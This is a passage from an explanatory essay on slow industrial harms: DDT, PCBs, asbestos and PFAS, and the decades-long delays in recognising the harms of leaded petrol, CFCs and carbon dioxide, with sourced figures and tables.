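The number of entries depends on the minimum share of emissions required for one. The table uses a tenth of fossil emissions, which is arbitrary but workable. Under the final-use rule, steam probably falls just short of this minimum, even over the whole period since 1850, because steam engines burned only part of the coal used before 1950. The Shapley row uses the first set of illustrative numbers and converts the shares into fractions of an entry.

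| Rule | Steam power | Combustion engines | Electrification | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that burns the fuel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Final use | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What people would not have emitted without it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fuel alone to blame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, or 1 if fossil energy is on the list |

The three entries under the third rule describe the same warming, so a forecaster cannot treat them as three independent disasters. Attributing land-use emissions to the domestication of plants would add one more entry under any of the whole-number rules.

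## DDT, PCBs, asbestos and PFAS: further slow harms of industrial materials

Four other materials make it less likely that leaded petrol, CFCs and fossil fuels are just unlucky exceptions in a good record. Mokyr's list of harmful inventions also includes the insecticide DDT and asbestos, and two families of industrial chemicals, PCBs and PFAS, have a similar history. Manufacturers valued all four partly because they last, which is also why they stayed in soil, water, animals and human lungs long after people had finished with them.

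### DDT

The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects. It holds open the channels that let sodium into nerve cells, so the nerves keep firing until the insect dies. DDT was cheap, and a single coat on a wall could kill mosquitoes for months. Armies used it in the Second World War against lice that carried typhus, and farmers then sprayed it on cotton and many other crops.

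DDT barely dissolves in water but dissolves readily in fat, so an animal that eats contaminated food stores much of the DDT, along with its main breakdown product, DDE. A predator then takes in what all its prey have stored. In a salt marsh on Long Island, George Woodwell and colleagues (1967) found 0.04 parts per million of DDT and related residues in plankton and 75 parts per million in a gull, nearly 1,900 times as much.

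Birds of prey feed at the top of such food chains. The British biologist Derek Ratcliffe was investigating why peregrine falcons had become scarce when he noticed broken eggs in their nests. Ratcliffe (1967), in *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*, compared records from before and after 1950:

| Species | Earlier nests with broken eggs | Later nests with broken eggs |
|---|---|---|
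| Peregrine falcon | 3 of 109 (1904–50) | 47 of 168 (1951–66) |
| Golden eagle | 2 of 35 (1936–50) | 12 of 48 (1951–63) |
| Sparrowhawk | 1 of 24 (1943–50) | 8 of 27 (1951–60) |

The parents seemed to be destroying most of these eggs. According to Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey*, Ratcliffe suspected that the shells were weak and measured old museum eggs to find out when they had changed. His fuller 1970 paper, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness*, reports that shell weight relative to egg size fell by 19.1 per cent in peregrines, 17.2 per cent in sparrowhawks and 9.9 per cent in golden eagles. In peregrines and sparrowhawks the change began in 1946–47, just as DDT came into general use.

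Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found that American shells had thinned by a similar amount from 1947, which made it less likely that the timing was a coincidence. They also found that herring gull eggs with more pesticide residue had thinner shells. When researchers then fed DDE to captive kestrels, birds that ate more of it laid eggs with thinner shells, and the relationship between DDE in the egg and shell thickness was the same as in wild kestrels.

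Peregrines had stopped breeding in the eastern United States by the mid-1960s. DDT contributed to the decline, and in Britain so did another insecticide, dieldrin, which poisoned adult birds outright. The harm to people is less clear. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but nobody has a reliable estimate of deaths.

Two American government biologists, Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins, warned in 1946 that DDT could harm fish and wildlife. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* made the problem widely known in 1962. Hungary banned DDT in 1968, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ended nearly all uses in the United States in 1972.

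DDT probably saved millions of people from malaria worldwide, and perhaps tens of millions, far more than it is known to have killed. In India alone, malaria killed about 800,000 people a year in the late 1940s and hardly any by the mid-1960s, after a national campaign that relied mainly on DDT. Preventing that many deaths for a decade would save 8 million lives, though drugs and drainage deserve some of the credit. In 1970 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences credited DDT with preventing 500 million deaths in little more than two decades. That estimate seems too high, because it implies about 25 million deaths prevented a year, several times as many as malaria is thought to have caused in any year of the twentieth century.

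The American ban on DDT exempted public health uses, and one of the worst malaria resurgences came before it. Sri Lanka cut its malaria cases from about 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, stopped routine spraying, and had an epidemic by 1968. This weakens the claim by some of Carson's critics that she is to blame for later malaria deaths. Heavy spraying on farms also helped mosquitoes evolve resistance, so restricting DDT in agriculture helped keep it effective against disease. The critics have a better case in South Africa, which gave up DDT in 1996, had a surge in malaria, and brought DDT back in 2000.

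The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, included DDT among its first 12 substances or groups, as *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* notes. The treaty still lets countries spray DDT against insects that carry disease.

### PCBs

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oily compounds made of two linked carbon rings that carry up to ten chlorine atoms. Manufacturers filled transformers and capacitors with PCBs because they withstand heat and do not conduct electricity, and also mixed them into paints and plastics. Commercial production began in 1929, according to *A Review of Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) Pollution in the Air*, and *Tailorable Nanoparticles for Magnetic Water Cleaning of Polychlorinated Biphenyls* puts total output at 1 to 1.5 million tonnes. PCBs leak from old equipment and building materials, travel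 through air and water, and collect in fat as DDT does.

Factory workers who handled PCBs developed severe skin disease, and in 1937 the Harvard physiologist Cecil Drinker reported liver damage in rats exposed to related compounds and mixtures containing PCBs. But nobody knew that PCBs had spread through the environment until nearly thirty years later, when the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen discovered it by accident in 1966. He was measuring DDT in wildlife, and his instrument kept recording other substances he could not identify. They also turned up in eagle feathers from 1944, before DDT was in general use in Sweden, so they could not be traces of DDT. Jensen eventually identified them as PCBs and found them in his own family's hair.

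In 1968 PCBs leaked into rice oil at a Japanese factory and poisoned well over a thousand people. Ordinary doses do less obvious damage. Joseph and Sandra Jacobson (1996) tested 212 children in Michigan, many of whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish from the Great Lakes. At age 11, the children with the highest exposure in the womb were three times as likely as the others to have low IQ scores. As with lead, families may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Nobody has produced an accepted worldwide estimate of how many people PCBs have killed. Killer whales carry far higher doses than people because they eat at the top of long food chains and live for decades. Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues (2018) projected that PCBs threaten the survival of more than half of the killer whale populations they studied.

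Japan stopped making PCBs in 1972, and the United States banned their manufacture in 1979. Under the Stockholm Convention, countries should take equipment containing PCBs out of use by 2025 and deal safely with the resulting waste by 2028. In April 2025 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that both goals seemed out of reach, with only 30 per cent of countries on track.

Most of the remaining PCB cleanup is in poorer countries. *Assessment of Perceptions and Cancer Risks of Workers* describes a survey in Myanmar that found 119 transformers above the treaty's limit, 110 of them still in use. Worldwide, 14 million tonnes of contaminated equipment and waste oil still have to be destroyed, according to *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food*. That is about ten times the weight of all the PCBs ever made, because a small amount of PCB contaminates a whole transformer.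 Some of the old oil is used in skin cream and hair pomade instead of being destroyed. Destroying all the equipment and oil would cost an estimated 14 to 70 billion dollars, while the main international fund for such work had less than 1 billion for all long-lasting pollutants in its most recent cycle at the time.

The bans have still worked, but slowly. In *Spatial and Temporal Trends of Persistent Organic Pollutants across Europe*, measurements at 32 sites show PCB levels in the air halving about every six years. At that rate, they take roughly twenty years to fall by 90%.

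### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into strong, thin fibres. The fibres do not burn and they resist chemicals, which made them useful in pipe insulation, cement sheets, ships and brake linings. Anyone who cuts or breaks these products can release fibres small enough to breathe in.

The lungs cannot get rid of the longest asbestos fibres. Immune cells normally swallow foreign particles, but many asbestos fibres are longer than the cells and do not dissolve. The cells keep trying to swallow them and release reactive molecules that scar the lung and damage DNA. Cancers usually appear 20 to 50 years after the first exposure. In *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) records that the EPA has linked chrysotile, the most widely used type of asbestos, to cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary, mesothelioma (a cancer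 of the lining around the lungs and other organs) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs).

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898. In 1930 a government study found asbestosis in 95 of 363 British asbestos workers, and Parliament soon required dust controls in some factories. In 1955 Richard Doll showed that men with at least 20 years in one asbestos works had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, a finding the company had tried to stop him from publishing.

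American manufacturers had been keeping such findings quiet for longer. In letters from 1935 that surfaced in lawsuits in the 1970s, executives at Raybestos-Manhattan and Johns-Manville agreed that the less publicity asbestosis received, the better for them. Companies also paid for animal experiments on condition that they controlled publication. The researcher Leroy Gardner told them in 1943 that most of a small group of exposed mice had developed tumours, but the account published in 1951 left out the cancers. In 1949, a Johns-Manville doctor recommended not telling men that their X-rays showed early signs of asbestosis while they still felt well. The men went on working in the dust, which made the disease worse.

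Sugio Furuya and colleagues (2018) estimated that asbestos kills about 255,000 people a year, about 233,000 of them through exposure at work. Most of the others lived near mines and factories or lived with a worker who brought dust home on his clothes. A group that campaigns against asbestos puts American deaths at 40,000 a year, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Because the cancers take so long to appear, people will keep dying for decades in countries that have already stopped using asbestos.

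Iceland introduced the first general ban on asbestos in 1983, and dozens of countries have followed. The United States tried in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down most of the ban in 1991. The EPA's next attempt, a March 2024 rule, covers only one type of asbestos, chrysotile, and only its remaining uses. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell lists diaphragms for making chlorine, gaskets for chemical plants, and some brake parts among those uses.

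In June 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider even this limited rule, but it reversed that decision in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). The agency then defended the rule in the Fifth Circuit. On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge, because neither the chemical industry nor the unions and health groups on the other side had shown in time that the rule harmed their members. The rule therefore stands, but its legality is undecided. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) points out that another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride. The 2024 rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings, according to Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026).

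### PFAS

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a family of more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals in which fluorine has replaced all the hydrogen on at least one carbon atom. Many PFAS repel both water and grease, so manufacturers put them in pan coatings, rainproof jackets, food packaging and firefighting foam. The carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry, according to the European Commission's *PFAS pollution*. Sunlight and bacteria can hardly break it, which is why people call PFAS "forever chemicals".

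PFOA and PFOS are the two best-studied PFAS. They travel easily in groundwater and reach people mainly through drinking water and food. In the body they attach to blood proteins rather than collecting in fat, and the amount of PFOA in someone's blood takes years to fall by half. Nearly all Americans have some in their blood.

Much of the evidence on health comes from the area around a DuPont plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, which had used PFOA, also known as C8, to make Teflon since 1951. A farmer whose cattle were dying hired the lawyer Rob Bilott, and the case led to a class action on behalf of people with contaminated water. The settlement paid for a health study in which about 69,000 residents gave blood samples and filled in health questionnaires in 2005 and 2006. Their median PFOA level was 28 nanograms per millilitre, compared with about 4 for Americans in general.

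Three epidemiologists, chosen by both sides, then estimated each person's past exposure and followed their health. In 2011 and 2012 they reported a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The legal settlement defined a probable link as one more likely than not, a lower standard than scientists usually set. The cancer results were also imprecise. Vaughn Barry and colleagues (2013) estimated that the risk of testicular cancer rose by 34 per cent for each 2.7-fold increase in lifetime exposure, with a margin of error that just reached no increase. Later research has strengthened the case, and an international cancer agency now classes PFOA as carcinogenic to humans and PFOS as possibly so, according to The New Lede's *EPA walks back PFAS drinking water protections*.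 There is no accepted estimate of how many people PFAS have killed.

Lawsuits also released thousands of pages of company documents. Nadia Gaber, Lisa Bero and Tracey Woodruff (2023) examined a collection from DuPont and 3M, which supplied the PFOA. In 1961 DuPont's head of toxicology warned that these chemicals enlarged the livers of rats at low doses. By 1970 a company laboratory had found PFOA highly toxic when inhaled. In 1980 the companies learned that two of eight pregnant workers exposed to PFOA had babies with birth defects. Eight births are too few to prove a cause, but DuPont did not report the cases to the government and later claimed in an internal memo that it knew of no evidence of birth defects. DuPont also found PFOA in local tap water in 1984 and did not tell the people drinking it. In 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's complaint that it had withheld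 information.

The European Union restricted most uses of PFOS in 2006. Companies have often replaced a restricted PFAS with a closely related one. DuPont, for example, replaced PFOA with GenX, which has itself become a pollutant. To stop such substitutions, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed in 2023 to ban nearly all PFAS. The EU's risk committee estimates that a full restriction could cut PFAS emissions by about 96 per cent over 30 years (Mondaq, *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH*, 2026).

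The last scientific opinion on that proposal came on 19 November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) reports that the EU's socio-economic committee supported a ban on the PFAS family with exemptions for particular uses, but left many of those exemptions undecided. The European Commission now has to draft a law for member states to vote on. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) expects a text in early 2027 and describes heavy lobbying for exemptions. National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026) reports that in March one law firm did not expect publication until 2029 or 2030, with most exemptions lasting another 13.5 years. On that timetable, some uses would continue into the 2040s.

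The US EPA set its first national limits for PFAS in drinking water in April 2024, at 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS and 10 for three others, including GenX. In May 2026 it proposed giving water suppliers until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits, and dropping the other three limits along with a limit on mixtures. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither proposal was final by 21 November, although *Key landmark regulations against 'forever' toxins removed by Trump administration* (LaMotte, 2026) described the limits as already gone. Industry and water utilities are also challenging the 2024 limits in a federal appeals court, which heard arguments in September, according to the Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

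American clean-up policy is more settled. In August the same court upheld the EPA's power to make polluters pay for removing PFOA and PFOS. National Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay* (2026) reports that industry groups did not appeal further before the deadline.

### Whether the four strengthen the objection

| | DDT | PCBs | Asbestos | PFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Killing insects | Electrical equipment | Insulation, cement, brakes | Non-stick and waterproof products, foams |
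| Useful and harmful property | Keeps killing insects for months; dissolves in fat | Chemically stable; dissolves in fat | Fibres that neither burn nor dissolve | Carbon–fluorine bond |
| Main route of harm | Food chains | Food chains | Breathing dust | Drinking water and food |
| Best estimate of harm | Collapse of some bird populations; human toll unknown | Threat to killer whales; human toll unknown | About 255,000 deaths a year | Probable links to six conditions; death toll unknown |
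| Early warning | 1946 | 1937 | 1898 | 1961, inside DuPont |
| First ban or broad restriction | Hungary, 1968 | Japan, 1972 | Iceland, 1983 | EU, 2006 (PFOS) |
| Position in late 2026 | Allowed for disease control | 2025 goal missed by most countries, 2028 goal unlikely | US chrysotile rule in force | EU law awaited; some US limits may go |

These cases make it hard to treat leaded petrol and CFCs as freak accidents. They do not show how often industrial materials cause this kind of harm, because all four were chosen for the harm they did. LeCun's examples of false alarms had the opposite bias. The US government's inventory contains more than 86,000 industrial chemicals, and most have no comparable record of harm, though regulators have studied many of them very little.

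Asbestos is the only one of the four with a usable death toll, and its deaths fall well below the thresholds for catastrophe. At 255,000 deaths a year, it kills about 2.5 million people in a decade, or 0.03 per cent of humanity. Steinhardt's strict definition requires 1 per cent. His looser list requires 0.1 per cent with no time limit, which asbestos would take just over thirty years to reach at that rate. Its victims were mostly workers and their neighbours, so even much heavier use would have left most of humanity unexposed. The four cases add little to a base rate if industrial chemistry counts as a single technology.

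None of the four had a known way of causing human extinction. PFAS came closest to reaching everyone, but at ordinary doses they raise the risk of particular diseases rather than killing most of the people exposed. A chemical as widespread as PFAS that damaged human reproduction as badly as DDE damaged falcons' would have been far more dangerous. Falcon eggshells had been thinning for about twenty years before Ratcliffe published the explanation. Governments record human births much more carefully than anyone recorded falcon eggs, so they would probably have noticed a steep fall in births within a few years, but removing the chemical from the water supply and from people's blood would have taken much longer.

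## Why recognition took decades

Four main factors delayed recognition of the harm from lead, CFCs and carbon dioxide. One was the lack of a baseline. Nobody had kept blood from before the industrial use of lead, so doctors in the 1950s could compare their patients only with people who had also breathed exhaust fumes and eaten from soldered cans. Derek Ratcliffe, by contrast, could date the thinning of falcon eggshells because collectors had kept eggs from before DDT. Companies also controlled much of the research, scientists' instruments and expectations suited a different kind of damage, and some effects took decades to stand out from natural variation.

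### Lead levels that looked normal

Robert Kehoe, the most influential American expert on lead from the 1920s to the 1960s, taught at the University of Cincinnati and worked for the makers of tetraethyl lead. He found lead in the blood of factory workers who never handled the additive, and concluded that some lead in the human body was normal. Critics objected that these workers might have absorbed lead from the factory too. Kehoe then tested people in a village outside Mexico City, found lead in them as well, and took this as confirmation. He had also found lead in their dishes, but did not think it mattered. In *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (Kehoe, 1960), he still called lead in human tissues "inevitable".

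He was partly right, since rocks and soil contain lead and everyone takes in a little. His experiments on volunteers also suggested that the body soon excretes as much lead as it takes in, which made a steady intake seem harmless. But all his subjects had already been exposed to industrial lead, so the experiments couldn't show how much lead a person would have without it.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), encountered the problem of lead contamination while trying to calculate the age of the Earth. He had to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, and lead from the air and from his own chemicals kept spoiling the results. He built one of the first clean rooms, with filtered air. According to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*, he also purified his own reagents because he did not trust commercial ones. These precautions later let him measure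 lead in seawater and snow at levels that contamination would have hidden in other laboratories.

In 1965 Patterson published a comparison between the lead people typically absorbed and the amount they would absorb in a natural environment. Caltech's *Lead*, a magazine article from the same year, gives his estimates:

| Source | Natural absorption (micrograms a day) | Typical absorption in 1965 (micrograms a day) |
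|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Smoking 30 cigarettes a day | None | 10 |

The average American had 0.25 parts per million of lead in their blood. That was a third to a half of the level at which doctors diagnosed poisoning, and Patterson estimated that it was about 100 times the natural level.

Patterson could also show where much of the lead came from. Lead has several isotopes, atoms of slightly different weight, and their proportions vary from one ore to another. He and his colleagues found the same proportions in the air of Los Angeles, in petrol from San Diego and in snow high on Mount Lassen, a remote Californian volcano. Lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times had different proportions.

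The weak point in Patterson's argument was his estimate of the natural level of lead in people, which he had inferred from the ratios between lead and similar metals rather than measured. He later found that ancient Peruvian skeletons contained hundreds of times less lead than modern bones, which supported his estimate. Studies of children, such as Needleman's work on milk teeth, were still needed to show that levels so far above the natural one were harmful.

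### Kehoe's rule

Leaded petrol had been on sale for more than forty years by the time Patterson published, although its dangers had caused alarm from the start. In October 1924 workers making tetraethyl lead at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five of them died. Workers also died at plants in Deepwater, New Jersey, and Dayton, Ohio. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference for later that month. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes what followed.

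Kehoe treated the poisoning of factory workers and the possible danger to the public as separate problems. Everyone agreed that the workers' deaths had to stop, and better precautions could protect them. He promised that the company would withdraw leaded petrol if anyone showed that it was dangerous to the public, but argued that until then it should not give up such a useful product on the basis of opinion. The medical director of a New York hospital proposed instead that leaded petrol stay off the market until someone had shown it was not poisonous. Kehoe's position prevailed, and the historian Alan Loeb later named it the Kehoe rule.

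The rule allows a slow poison to do its damage while researchers are still collecting evidence, even though it sounds like ordinary respect for evidence. Critics had little evidence in 1925 because leaded petrol had been on sale for only two years, and most of the available data came from the industry or from studies it had sponsored. Loeb pointed out that the rule protected the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, whatever the outcome. The company would be vindicated if lead proved harmless, and otherwise it could keep selling the additive for the many years it would take to prove harm, while the public bore the risk.

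The conference asked for an independent investigation, and a committee of seven experts reported in January 1926. It found no good grounds for a ban "at present", but warned that much wider use might create new hazards and that small amounts of lead stored in the body might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". Heart disease, which accounts for most of the deaths that researchers now attribute to lead, fits that description. The committee wanted the investigation to continue, but the Public Health Service declined to pay for it and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry.

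Sales of leaded petrol resumed in June 1926. The industry built Kehoe a laboratory, financed most of his research and paid all but one dollar a year of his salary. In 1966 he told a Senate hearing that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the makers of lead additives. By the early 1970s refiners were adding more than 270,000 tons of lead a year to American petrol, according to Nriagu.

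Industry money does not make a measurement false, and Kehoe's safety measures did help factory workers. The larger problem was that he defined lead poisoning by its visible symptoms and believed that it did not occur in young children with blood lead levels below about 80 µg/dL. Anyone using that definition had little reason to test the intelligence of children who seemed healthy, and few researchers without industry funding could do so.

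Defenders of leaded petrol were still using Kehoe's argument in 1975, when J. F. Cole objected that nobody can prove any substance absolutely safe. That is true, but regulators can require particular studies before a product spreads, as they do with new medicines, without demanding certainty. The 1926 committee had asked for less, since its proposal would have let sales continue while someone other than the seller watched for harm.

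### The ozone hole and the satellite data

Scientists took several years to notice that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, even though no company controlled the measurements. One reason was that they expected a much smaller loss. After Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974, models predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone mainly at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is little of it. Total ozone overhead would then fall by only about 1 per cent a decade, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018). Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on NASA's satellite measurements, recall that nobody expected to detect so small a change for at least ten years.

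The lowest October ozone values over Halley, a British research station in Antarctica, fell by 40 per cent between 1975 and 1984, according to Transcend Media Service's *The Chance Discovery That Averted Ecological Disaster*. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published this finding in May 1985. They might have seen it sooner, but observers had recorded years of readings on paper, and the team Shanklin joined had a large backlog to process (UKRI's *Meet the scientist who discovered the hole in the ozone layer*). The Halley programme was also not originally meant to track long-term change (Shanklin, 2010, *Reflections on the ozone hole*). The three hesitated to publish, too, because the values were far below anything scientists thought possible, according to the obituary *Joseph Farman 1930-2013* (2013).

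In the popular account, a NASA satellite had recorded the ozone hole for years, but its software discarded the low readings as errors, and NASA found them only after British scientists had published. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, admits that he told this story himself before he checked it.

The software did treat the readings as suspect. It estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles, whose totals ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. (Schmidt puts the cut-off at 180 units.) But it kept the data, and the scientists in charge noticed the flags. Their account, together with letters from the time, gives this sequence:

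- **October 1983:** Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units at Halley. He sent the letter to a centre that did not manage the ozone satellite, and there is no record that it reached the right team.
- **Mid-1984:** The satellite team, which was running about nine months behind, processed the data for October 1983. It saw the cluster of flags, ruled out a fault in the satellite and compared the readings with those from the South Pole station. The station had reported normal values of about 300 units. Its readings were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, but nobody knew that yet.
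- **October 1984:** New readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite.
- **December 1984:** The team submitted a summary of its results for a conference in Prague.
- **May 1985:** The British paper appeared.
- **August 1985:** The NASA team showed its first map of the hole in Prague.

Farman was less forgiving in an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article. He said the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data while no one was looking, and complained that agencies would spend millions on a satellite but would not pay one person to examine its data. Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own work, but the summary from December 1984 supports their claim to have found the low values before the British paper came out. Farman's complaint also has some merit, since closer monitoring might have revealed the hole months earlier.

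The flags therefore caused little of the delay, and the faulty readings from the South Pole probably caused more. Poor communication also contributed. The British team had not sent its Halley data to the world archive that NASA used for comparison. At a conference in 1984, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had reported unusually low ozone over another Antarctic station, but hardly anyone noticed.

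These mishaps delayed recognition by a year or two. The lack of instruments that could detect the earliest damage delayed it much longer. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used simulations to ask when scientists could have detected ozone loss with today's satellites in place since 1950. They compared the loss caused by industrial chemicals with the random variation in 16 model runs. The human effect stood out by 1957, high above the tropics, where ozone varies least. Most of it came from carbon tetrachloride, a dry-cleaning and degreasing solvent used since the 1930s, rather than from CFCs. MIT News' *Scientists find ozone depletion began decades before discovery of ozone hole* reports that air trapped in polar ice shows the solvent building up by the 1940s.

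The result is hypothetical, and even with such a satellite, someone in 1957 would have needed a reason to look for a tiny ozone loss in that part of the atmosphere. Molina and Rowland provided one in 1974 by working out from chemistry what CFCs would do, without measuring any loss.

### A warming signal hidden by natural variation

Scientists also used chemistry and physics to predict global warming early. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C. At the rate people then burned coal, the doubling would have taken more than a thousand years, and he later wrote that a milder climate would be welcome. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, collected records from weather stations around the world and argued that warming had begun. Most meteorologists doubted him, and he too expected the warming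 to be beneficial.

Charles Keeling began precisely measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958 and within a few years showed that it was rising steadily. In 1965, President Johnson's science advisers warned in a report that by 2000 the increase might cause measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate. A committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the available models in 1979 and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. The committee added that the oceans could delay the warming for decades by absorbing heat.

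None of these scientists could prove the point with a thermometer, because global temperature also rises and falls naturally from year to year. Suppose that natural variation is typically 0.15°C and that a cautious scientist wants to see twice that much warming, or 0.3°C, before attributing it to people. The waiting time depends on how fast the planet warms:

- At 0.05°C a decade, it takes 60 years.
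- At 0.2°C a decade, it takes 15 years.

Human-caused warming was hard to detect because some natural climate swings last for decades, and in the middle of the twentieth century particles from smokestacks offset much of the warming. In 1990 the IPCC thought that unequivocal detection was "not likely for a decade or more". Five years later it found that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence. *On human fingerprints of climate change* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) describes how the IPCC's wording grew firmer from one assessment to the next.

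The signal of climate change was clearer in the stratosphere than near the ground. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, where more of the gas lets the thin air radiate more heat to space. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) estimated that scientists with modern instruments and climate models in 1860 could have identified this cooling by about 1885, before the first petrol car. It would have been detectable even though carbon dioxide rose by only 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, according to the Californian news station KEYT, because temperatures in the upper stratosphere vary little and natural causes produce a different pattern of change. Warming in the lower atmosphere emerged only in the second half of the twentieth century, according to Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment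 Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*. Much of the delay in detecting climate change therefore came from having thermometers only near the ground.

The oil company Exxon knew about as much as anyone about global warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all 16 temperature projections they could find in 12 of the company's documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists produced 12 of these projections, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside researchers. Between 63 and 83 per cent were consistent with the warming that followed, depending on the method of comparison. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the average of 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

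The company's scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Across 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, the median estimate was the year 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced detection in 1995, within that range.

Exxon emphasised doubt in public. An internal memo from 1988 recommended stressing the uncertainty in the science. As late as 2004 the company said that scientific uncertainties limited anyone's ability to determine the human role in recent climate change. Supran and Oreskes have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to read their conclusions with care. However, anyone can check the projections against measured temperatures.

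*Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* quotes the company's defence that its understanding developed along with that of other scientists. Its findings largely support this. Exxon had no secret proof of warming in 1982, and any government could have got the same forecast from its own scientists. The evidence against Exxon is that it publicly contradicted its internal forecasts, even after other scientists had confirmed them.

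### How long each delay lasted

The table compares dates for the three harms, and some of the dates are matters of judgement. "Acceptance" for lead means agreement that ordinary exposure harmed children who had no symptoms. This has no exact date, so the table uses 1985, when American health authorities lowered their threshold for concern to 25 µg/dL. For carbon dioxide, first use is Newcomen's steam engine, and the first warning is the 1965 report, because Arrhenius and Callendar did not consider warming a danger. The controls are American rules on lead in petrol and on CFCs in spray cans, and the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that governments agreed in 1997 but that became binding only in 2005. New York City banned leaded petrol after the deaths of 1924, but the table does not count this as a control because the city later lifted the ban.

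| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1923 | About 1930 | 1712 |
| First credible warning | 1923 or earlier | 1974 | 1965 |
| Scientific acceptance | About 1985 | 1987 | 1995 |
| Lasting control agreed | 1973 | 1978 | 1997 |
| **From first use to warning** | None | 44 years | 253 years |
| **From warning to acceptance** | 62 years | 13 years | 30 years |
| **From warning to control** | 50 years | 4 years | 32 years |
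| **From first use to control** | 50 years | 48 years | 285 years |

Public health experts and trade unionists were worried about leaded petrol before it first went on sale, so the whole delay lay between warning and action. CFCs, by contrast, were in use for 44 years before anyone saw the danger. The American government acted four years later, nine years before an aircraft campaign over Antarctica settled the cause of the ozone hole.

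In all three cases, most of the pollution followed a credible warning. About four-fifths of all fossil carbon dioxide emissions came after the 1965 warning, although most of the years of emissions were before it. Manufacturers made more than half of all CFCs after the 1974 warning.

Those warnings look more decisive in hindsight than they were, because the table includes only the ones that proved correct. People at the time also heard warnings that proved wrong. According to a survey that Supran and colleagues cite, about 14 per cent of the scientific papers on future climate published between 1965 and 1977 predicted cooling. Far more predicted warming, so a government that followed the majority would have prepared for the right danger, but it would have had to act about twenty years before measurements confirmed the warming.

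## How CFCs and leaded petrol were phased out, and whether this shows that societies correct themselves

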